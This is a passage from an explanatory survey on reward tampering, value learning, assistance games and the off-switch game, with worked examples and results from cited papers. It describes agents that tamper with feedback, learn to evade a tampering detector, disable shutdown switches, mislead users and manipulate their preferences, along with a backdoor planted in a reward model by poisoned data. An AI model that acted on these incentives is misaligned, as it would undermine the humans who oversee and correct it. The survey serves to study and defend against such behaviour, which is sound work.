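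When the user keeps giving feedback, the agent's behaviour can influence the user's judgements and, through them, the future reward function. Designers therefore have to choose between a fixed reward model that the agent can game and an updated one that it may be able to steer. Leike and colleagues mention planning with the current reward function as a solution, but this removes the incentive to steer the reward function only if the agent also ignores future changes to it.

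Tampering with training data can have lasting effects. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tested a reward model with a backdoor created by poisoned training data. Whenever the word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt, the model reversed its ranking of the answers. People, not an agent, planted this backdoor, but it shows that somebody with access to the feedback could corrupt a reward model without touching its code.

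### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to remove the incentive for feedback tampering while leaving tampering possible. In their setting, a supervisor gives each action an approval score for how good it would be to take in the current situation, including its long-term consequences. The agent can then be myopic and choose the action with the highest expected approval, because the supervisor has already considered those consequences.

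Myopia alone does not prevent tampering. Suppose a supervisor would honestly give 0.8 for doing the task and 0 for tampering, but successful tampering changes every approval score to 1. With ordinary, coupled feedback, the supervisor scores the action the agent has just carried out. The agent receives 0.8 for the task and 1 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

With decoupled feedback, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Only the answer about the second action changes the policy. If the agent tampers half the time, the scores are:

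| The question is about | Approval if the agent did the task | Approval if the agent tampered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tampering | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Coupled feedback compares the 0.8 in the first row with the 1 in the second. Decoupled feedback compares the two averages, so the task scores higher, with 0.9 against 0.5. Tampering still inflates the scores, but it also inflates the task's score.

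The advantage shrinks as tampering becomes more common. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the task averages $0.8(1-p) + p$ and tampering averages $p$, a difference of $0.8(1-p)$. The difference is 0.4 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.008 at $p = 0.99$. An agent that always tampers learns nothing from its feedback. The method therefore works best for an agent that rarely tampers at the start.

Uesato and colleagues' proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to every approval, so they don't cover this example, where tampering replaces the approval. Under their assumption, an honest approval $\delta(s,k)$ for action $k$ in state $s$ becomes $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, where $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. If tampering added 1 to every approval in this example, the averages at $p=0.5$ would be 1.3 and 0.5, and the difference would be 0.8 for every value of $p$.

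One of their two algorithms is a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ of choosing each action. The average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

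The last term splits into a product because the agent drew the two actions independently. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others. This leaves the update the agent would have received from honest approval. With coupled feedback, $c_{s'}$ depends on the action being scored, so the term doesn't split and the corruption stays in the update.

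The other algorithm is a version of Q-learning. Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between its estimates approach the true differences in approval. The proof relies on correcting for how the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the same feedback can produce an agent that tampers, so the feedback alone doesn't determine an agent's incentives.

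### When decoupling fails

Tampering doesn't affect all approvals equally in many real settings, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption fails for "self-aggrandising" actions, which raise approval only for questions about the same action. Suppose that tampering makes the supervisor give 1 when asked about tampering but doesn't change her approval of 0.8 for the task. Tampering's average approval is then $p$, so training reduces tampering if $p$ is below 0.8 and increases it if $p$ is above 0.8. Uesato and colleagues expect that their method could still work if such actions are rare enough at every step, but they haven't proved it.

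The proofs also assume that the supervisor's honest approval is accurate. This assumption is demanding, because she must judge actions that the agent didn't carry out and whose results she never sees. Leike and colleagues based their case for reward modelling on the opposite situation, in which people see an outcome and judge whether it is good. They regard feedback on the long-term value of actions as limiting because the user has to know roughly how to do the task. Decoupled approval protects against tampering but loses part of what made human judgement attractive.

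### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested these ideas in the simulated 3D world described in *REALab* (2020), where feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents a number, so an agent can change the feedback it receives by pushing the blocks.

The main task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a door was worth 10 but ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

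| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval, coupled | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from approval, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval, coupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from approval, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
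| Comparison agent with secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The comparison agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed them at the same rate.

Most of the reduction in tampering came from moving from standard reinforcement learning to myopic approval, which cut it from 78% to 26% or 18%. The myopic agents threw or carried the blocks only when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. It would presumably help more in a task where the opportunity to tamper lies directly on the agent's path, or where a single high-level action could start a long sequence of tampering.

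The detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. But when Uesato and colleagues used it as a penalty during training, the agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

As far as Uesato and colleagues knew, these were the first experiments on tampering incentives in agents controlled by neural networks. They are now mainly of historical interest. The approval came from a network trained with access to the true reward, not from people. The approval agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise, and most results average only two training runs. Moving a block is also more like bumping into a sensor than persuading a supervisor.

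### Agents that change the judges

Uesato and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and learns to maximise her reported satisfaction. Over time, it may make her easier to satisfy. They mention that she might become inclined to give high ratings or might acquire simpler preferences.

Decoupling helps if the user becomes more generous about everything, because her ratings rise by a similar amount whatever she is asked and the increase cancels out. But if she comes to prefer whatever the assistant finds easiest to provide, her ratings rise for that and not for the alternatives, so asking her about a different action no longer helps.

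Suppose a news app can show a user either long articles or short angry clips. At first, she rates each week of articles 0.8 and each week of clips 0.4. After two weeks of clips, her taste changes and she rates each further week of clips 0.9. Over 20 weeks, the ratings for articles total 16, while those for clips total $2 \times 0.4 + 18 \times 0.9 = 17$. Maximising the total therefore favours changing her taste, even though 20 weeks of clips would total only 8 by her original ratings.

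A myopic app would start with articles, because 0.8 is more than 0.4, and would have no reason to spend two weeks changing her taste. But if it happened to show her enough clips while exploring, her taste would change and the app would keep showing her clips. Even if it asked her to rate items it hadn't shown her, her ratings would reflect the changed taste.

Decoupling faces a further obstacle with language models, because a person has to read an answer to judge it, and reading it may influence her. An agent in REALab can ask for feedback on pushing a block without pushing it, but a language model can't get a rating for a flattering answer without showing somebody the flattery. Comparing two answers side by side cancels out anything that makes the reader more generous towards both, but not an influence that raises the rating of only one.

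Zhang and colleagues review studies from 2023 and 2024 that found reward models that favour flattery and prefer answers that seem right to people over answers that are right. This is evidence that training on human judgements can reward a model for influencing the judge. It is weaker evidence that the judge's preferences change, because a person who approves a convincing mistake may still want correct answers as much as before. Some of the behaviour is also closer to gaming than to tampering. A policy that benefits from a rater's ordinary oversights is exploiting a fallible judge, whereas an assistant that falsely tells the rater its program passed its tests is interfering with the feedback.

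Designers could collect ratings from people who have had no contact with the agent. It would be harder for the agent to change these raters gradually, though a persuasive answer could still mislead them, and they would know less about what a particular user needs. Designers could instead hold the agent to the user's original preferences, but that would rule out changes she would later welcome. A good music teacher, for example, changes what her students enjoy, and most of them are glad of it afterwards. Counting only later ratings would allow this kind of teaching, but it would also allow the news app. The ratings don't show which changes the user would accept, so somebody has to decide that before the feedback can count as evidence of what she wants.

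## Can the goal be an unknown that the agent has to infer?

A reward model gives an agent one scoring function to maximise, mistakes included. In value learning, the agent treats the true goal as an unknown quantity. It assigns a probability to each of several goals its designers might have meant, and revises those probabilities as it observes more. Ratings, instructions and corrections then count as evidence about the goal, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. The agent gains nothing by tampering with this evidence, because doing so does not achieve the goal.

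### Averaging over possible goals

Dewey defined such an agent in the same 2011 paper as the observation-utility maximiser. Let $h_k$ be everything the agent has done and observed before step $k$, and let $h$ be a possible complete history of the run. The agent picks the action $a_k$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_k, a_k) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

The inner sum is the average utility of a history across the candidate utility functions, weighted by each function's probability given all the evidence in that history. The outer sum weights each history by how likely the action is to lead to it.

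The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates Dewey's formula with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The drone assigns equal probability to its customer being at home or at work, and it can check which is true before it delivers. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking reduces the score by 0.1. Flying straight to either place is worth 0.5. If the drone scored the future with its present probabilities, checking first would be worth only 0.4, because each destination would still score 0.5 afterwards. Dewey's formula uses the probabilities the drone will have after checking, so checking first is worth 0.9.

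A value learner scores the future by its later beliefs about the goal, much as the hedonistic agent scored the future with its later utility function. The hedonistic agent therefore had reason to change that function, but a value learner's designers fix the rule $P(U \mid h)$ in advance, and the history $h$ includes the agent's own actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal $U$ after action $a$ and observation $o$ is proportional to $P(U)\,P(o \mid U, a)$. If the agent forges the observation, $o$ is equally likely whatever the true goal is, so the probabilities of the goals stay the same.

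Suppose a cleaning robot thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its owner wants the attic cleaned and a 1/3 chance that she wants the hall cleaned. It always succeeds in the hall but only 60% of the time in the attic. Doing the job she wants is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. The robot could forge a note from her asking for the easier job, the hall.

| Plan | Value the robot expects |
|---|---|
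| Start on the attic at once | 0.40 |
| Forge the note, knowing it is forged | 0.40 |
| Ask the owner, then do what she wants | 0.73 |
| Forge the note, with a rule that counts forged notes as genuine | 1.00 |

The forged note doesn't help the robot in the second row because it leaves the robot as unsure as before. In the last row, the robot has reason to forge the note because its rule for weighing evidence is wrong.

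*Value learners & wireheading* also points out that the inner sum in Dewey's formula is a function of the history. A value learner is therefore formally an agent with a single utility function over histories. Its designers still have to specify that function by choosing the candidate goals, their initial probabilities and the rule for weighing evidence.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter applied this idea to ordinary reward in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. In their chess example, a judge looks at the state $s$ and gives a reward equal to its true utility. The agent's sensor may distort this reward before the agent receives it as $r$. The agent has two kinds of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. The second also implies a probability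 $C(r \mid s)$ that an undistorted reward would be $r$. The value of an action is

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r).$$

An agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal can still have an incentive to tamper. If the agent assumes that every reward equals the true utility of the state, receiving $r$ rules out every utility function except those with $u(s) = r$. The average utility over the remaining functions is then $r$, so $V(a)$ becomes the expected reward that a standard agent maximises.

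In one example, the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth +1. With a working sensor, losing has an expected value of −1/3, which is worse than a neutral position, worth 0 either way. But if the agent loses and also makes its sensor always read 1, it will conclude that losing was the goal, so it expects a value of 1. Like the robot that counts forged notes as genuine, the agent arranges evidence for a goal that is easier to achieve.

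Everitt and Hutter's solution is to allow only actions for which $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ in every state the action might lead to. If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it is certain to receive a reward of 1, while an undistorted reward would be 1 with a probability of only 1/3. The constraint therefore forbids this action. For the actions that remain, they prove that the value reduces to

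$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u u(s)\, C(u).$$

The agent now scores losing at −1/3 and the neutral position at 0, so it avoids losing. It can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

The designers must choose initial probabilities for the utility functions, and these must agree with the agent's reward predictions wherever the sensor works. They do not have to list the forbidden actions or work out how the agent represents a broken sensor. In a test with 20 states, a standard agent always chose a distorted reward of 3, the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only undistorted states. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it does not rule out accidental tampering.

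### A goal that only the person knows

The person in these models only supplies evidence, but in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) she can also choose what to show the agent. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, usually by assuming that she maximises it. But someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible may be a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

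Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot. Both get the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter $\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, but both know the prior probability of each possible value. Researchers call games of this kind assistance games. If the robot learns that the human wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her rather than coming to want coffee itself. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot what she wants, and the robot has a reason to learn it.

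In one example, the human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. She makes two items first, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start, and $\theta$ is really 0.51. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips. The robot then infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, for a joint total of 46.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but the robot can infer that she values both about equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The robot can draw this inference only if it expects her to teach it.

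Everitt and colleagues call the general approach direct learning, and apply it to the rocks-and-diamonds grid. A direct learning agent maximises the intended reward, which depends on settings $\Theta_*$ that nothing in the grid can change. Stepping on a setting tile therefore gains it nothing. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds and not rocks, or rocks and not diamonds. With one diamond and two rocks available, the reward per step once everything is in place is:

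| Plan | If the user wants diamonds | If the user wants rocks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bring both rocks | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Visit the user first, then bring what she wants | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

If the agent knows that the user's update is trustworthy, it visits her as soon as possible. The current-reward-function agent that ignored future changes crossed her tile only because it was on the way, but this agent would make a detour to reach her. It would not revise its beliefs based on information from a source it knew to be untrustworthy.

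Everitt and colleagues show that the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for the user's data is to make the data more informative about the intended reward. They assume that the data do not directly affect the reward and, as was required of the reward function, are private and uninformative about the world.

### The off-switch game

The same reasoning can give an agent a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information, in which the action's value is random and only the human knows it.

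Suppose the action is worth +2 or −2 to her with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth 0 on average. If the robot defers to a person who makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, the expected value is

$$\tfrac12 \times 2(1-e) + \tfrac12 \times (-2)e = 1 - 2e.$$

This is 1 if she never errs and 0.8 if she errs 10% of the time. It reaches 0 at $e = 0.5$, when her decision is no better than a coin toss. The robot benefits from the switch because she is more likely to use it when the action would be bad, so it needs no special rule to leave the switch alone.

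More generally, let $p$ be the probability the robot gives to the action being good. Acting at once is worth $4p - 2$ and deferring is worth $2(p - e)$. Deferring is the best choice when

$$e < p < 1 - e.$$

If the human never errs, the robot never does worse by deferring to her than by the alternatives, and it does strictly better whenever it is unsure. If she errs 10% of the time, a robot that is more than 90% sure does better by bypassing her. Bypassing the human is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch.

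They also prove a version for beliefs about the action's value $U$ that follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$, and let $\pi'$ be its slope. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{she overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

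The first term is the benefit of her being more likely to allow better actions. The second is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version in which the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if she is not, it can leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

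### Deference fades

As an agent learns, it becomes less uncertain and so less willing to defer. Suppose the robot starts at $p = 0.5$, and a person who errs 10% of the time approves the action. The robot is now 90% sure, which is exactly the limit beyond which it prefers acting to deferring. If she approves the same kind of action again and her errors are independent, it is 98.8% sure. Acting at once is then worth 1.95, compared with 1.78 for deferring, so after two approvals the robot would act without asking.

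Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't fix this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Deferring less as it learns is dangerous if the robot is confident and wrong, but fine if its beliefs are accurate, because a person who still errs 10% of the time would then mostly be stopping good actions.

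The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. If she errs 10% of the time and the other source errs 2% of the time, using only the other source is worth 0.96, while deferring to her is worth 0.8. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together guarantee a CIRL agent will shut down appropriately. Two of these conditions are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what she has observed.

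### When the agent's model is wrong

An agent can be confidently wrong because of the model its designers supply. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a single wrong sign. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of the minus sign, and the agent calculates $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54.

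A faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it about $\theta$. It also disobeys an order to shut down, because it calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and continuing is worth at least 2. In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers her average outcome by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise this average by at most 1.9, so she expects to lose by using the agent, whatever orders she gives.

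The off-switch game theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the value of its actions are correct. Carey concludes that such theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". If the designers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders, the human can tell it to take the safe action and order a shutdown if it disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. But the faulty agent will avoid any place where the button works if it can find another route. Giving it a large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because agents without the fault would then shut down too.

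More evidence may not correct such mistakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the intended reward or its settings $\Theta_*$, so it cannot learn from data within the model how people's behaviour depends on their goals. The designers have to supply that relation and the initial probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest assuming that the user acts roughly rationally to achieve the intended task, but Everitt and colleagues note that this doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. The argument that an agent gains nothing by forging evidence also requires a correct model of forged evidence, so in practice it depends on the designers anticipating how an agent might forge it.

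An agent may also wrongly judge a genuine correction to be uninformative and ignore it. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore possible future changes to its learning process when it plans. The agent would then have no reason to stop its user from replacing that process if the process went wrong, so the user could still correct mistakes that the agent does not detect using its own model.

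Another option is to make shutdown independent of the agent's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* considers environments with a shutdown action and an action that replaces all later rewards with a large constant. It proves that an agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward cannot meet all five of an earlier paper's criteria for corrigibility across all such environments. It proposes separate objectives in a strict order of priority, with safety ahead of any task reward. A value learner that worked as intended would not count the constant as a gain, but the strict ordering still addresses Carey's objection, because a mistaken estimate of the task's value could no longer outweigh a shutdown order. The designers would still have to implement the safety objectives correctly.

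### Can behaviour reveal what people want?

Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, hate tea and always choose what she likes least, or have no preference and choose tea out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity applies to all behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour.

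Observing her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the agent knows what she would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. If $(p, R)$ explains the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, in which she wants the opposite and always pursues the opposite of what she wants. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the description, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

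Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that some absurd explanations are simpler than the true one. A realistic account has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An account in which a person wants nothing and just behaves as she does can leave out these details. This part of their argument is mostly qualitative, and simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it.

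They say this is "no reason for despair". People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour. Designers could build such assumptions into an agent. The weak assumption that people choose what they prefer more often than what they don't is enough to rule out the hypothesis that the woman hates tea. In the off-switch game, this means assuming that $e$ is below 0.5.

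Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. A common model, similar to the one used to train reward models on comparisons, assumes that people make random errors, and fewer of them when more is at stake. If someone keeps putting off a medical check-up she wants, an agent using this model will become increasingly sure that she doesn't want it. Some researchers have built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and inferred them together with the preferences. This works only for biases the designers think to include.

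### Pressing people for evidence

Even an agent with an accurate model of people has reason to seek more information than they want to give. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences. In the off-switch game with equal odds, a decision that is wrong 10% of the time is worth 0.8 to the robot, and one that is wrong 1% of the time is worth 0.98. The robot would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.18 elsewhere to get the more reliable decision.

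An agent that knows how much people dislike interrogation would count interrogating them as a harm, but only if at least some of its candidate goals include that harm. If the designers gave a probability of zero to every goal that includes privacy, Bayes' rule would keep that probability at zero however strongly the user objected.

### From small games to language models

Value learning takes a lot of computation, and shortcuts can bring back the incentives it was meant to remove. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a hypothetical system that flags pictures of the number nine, using a neural network that is retrained at every step on people's feedback. If the system scores its actions by the network it expects to have later, it would gain from a magic button that rewrote those people's minds. Looking only a fixed number of steps ahead also causes problems. An agent that counts the next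 ten steps has reason to make its later self count only the remaining nine, because otherwise the later self might sacrifice value in those nine steps for the sake of an extra one.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the complexity of solving CIRL exactly by an exponential factor. The method uses the fact that the human already knows the goal, and it also works with some models of people who are not fully rational. In the larger games this made solvable, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

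*AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that complex assistance games can now be solved in practice, and outlines how they could replace reinforcement learning from human feedback in the later training of language models. It claims that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the user's true goal rather than her feedback. For example, a chatbot would get no credit for persuading its user to accept a faulty program if she had wanted a working one.

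That claim seems too strong when deception serves the person's goal as the assistant understands it. If an assistant is 99% sure that an action is good and thinks its user wrongly rejects good actions 10% of the time, it may do better by misleading her than by asking. Training also requires a model of how people respond to the assistant, and *AssistanceZero* notes that the models in earlier work can differ significantly from real human behaviour. If the simulated person always notices a faulty program and a real user often doesn't, the assistant may treat the user's silence as evidence that the program works.

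## Can reward learning be made immune to the agent's influence?

An agent that learns its goal while it acts may be able to steer what it learns. The cleaning robot had reason to forge a note from its owner when its rule for weighing evidence counted forged notes as genuine. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out which learning rules allow such steering. "Online" means that the agent learns its reward function and maximises it in the same run, so the agent can optimise the user's feedback. For example, an algorithm that indirectly earns reward when its user enters a secret password correctly has reason to tell her the password while supposedly asking for it.

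### Choosing which parent to ask

Their main example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The banker reward function, $R_B$, gives 10 and the doctor reward function, $R_D$, gives 1, because they assume banking is the easier way to earn reward.

Suppose the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses its own goal, and it learns nothing from the answer.

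Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that gives the probability $P(R \mid h)$ of each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h).$$

The history appears twice in the inner sum. It determines both how much reward each function gives and which function the agent ends up with.

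A learning process is *riggable* if the expected reward function,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R,$$

depends on the agent's policy. For this child it is $R_B$ if the child asks the mother and $R_D$ if the child asks the father. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same for every policy, from every point in the run.

An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition, that learning the reward function amounts to finding out a fact about the world. Let $\mu$ stand for a possible environment. There must be fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ such that

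$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions can affect how much it discovers about its environment, but not which environment it is in. The child's rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents:

| What the child believes | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
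| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the second case, the child has an even chance of either goal whichever parent it asks, so it can't push the result in one direction. But its choice still matters in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the process were uninfluenceable, the right career would be a fact about that world that didn't depend on which parent the child asked. Instead, the child becomes certain of $R_B$ if it asks the mother and of $R_D$ if it asks the father.

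A designer could therefore test this rule on an agent that knew little about the parents and find it unriggable, even though it would be riggable for an agent that could predict the parents' answers.

### Losing on purpose

An agent can still benefit from manipulating an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. Whether or not it does this, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

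Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The construction may need a larger set of possible environments, but the set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

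This result offers only a limited safety guarantee. It also applies to the chess agent, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which losing on purpose is the best policy. The construction treats strange reward functions as the facts to be discovered. In the parents example, the world where both parents say "banker" gets the reward function $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$, which neither parent would recommend. An uninfluenceable process stops the agent from changing which reward function counts as correct, but the designers still have to make sure that this function is a sensible goal.

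Riggable processes have a further problem. Suppose that asking the mother costs the child 1 point under both reward functions:

| Whom the child asks | Banker reward | Doctor reward | Goal it adopts | Reward it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either reward function, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. The agent follows a policy that is sure to do worse than another under every reward function it might learn.

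They prove that an agent optimising an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also show that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling keeps the structure of the process but changes which reward functions the evidence points to. A particular riggable process may therefore cause no such sacrifice, but this depends on the reward functions its designers happened to use.

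### What the user would have said

Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function they sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what they wrote. If they tell it to maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write that function itself. They can fix this by telling it to maximise the function that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could still put its own function in the envelope, but that wouldn't help it find out what the function would otherwise have been.

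Armstrong and colleagues use this idea to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They choose a default policy $\pi_0$ and define

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

The agent works out what would have happened under the default policy and applies the original learning rule to that history instead of the real one.

Everitt and colleagues analyse this design under the name counterfactual reward function. Their diagram has two copies of the same run. In the actual copy, the agent's actions affect the states $S_t$ and the settings $\Theta_t$ of its implemented reward function. In the hypothetical copy, a "safe policy" chooses the actions, which leads to settings $\tilde\Theta_t$. Each reward takes the state from the actual copy and the settings from the hypothetical one:

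$$R_t = R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t).$$

No arrow leads from the agent's actions to the hypothetical settings, so changing them cannot be an instrumental goal. The actual settings affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. The agent may therefore want to make the actual settings more informative about the hypothetical ones, but it has no other reason to influence them. This conclusion, like the earlier one about current reward functions, assumes that the reward functions are private, uninformative and state-based.

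Suppose the safe policy in the rocks-and-diamonds grid is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has explored the grid knows that, under this policy, the user would have set the reward function to favour diamonds. It therefore gathers the diamond from the start, without having to visit her, and gains nothing from the setting tiles.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid with money to the north of the agent and a stethoscope to the south. The father stood one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step cost 0.1. The default policy walked to the mother, so they treated her answer as correct when they scored the agents. They trained each agent with Q-learning 1,000 times, and the best policies had these values:

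| What the parents will say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is closer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
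| The same answer from both, either equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a trip to hear an answer it already knows, because only the actual answer changes its reward function. In the second row, it refuses to ask, because until it asks, its reward function is an even mixture of the two goals, under which taking the money is worth 4.9. The third row is weaker evidence for the counterfactual agent, since its advantage there depends on counting the mother's answer as correct. The failure in the second row doesn't depend on that choice, because both parents would have said "doctor".

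Designers could make a similar change to the system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of each user's original preferences. The system would then have an incentive to show users posts they would like, but not to change their opinions. But if the model's training data include clicks by people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, the system will still be rewarded for that manipulation.

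### Where the counterfactual fails

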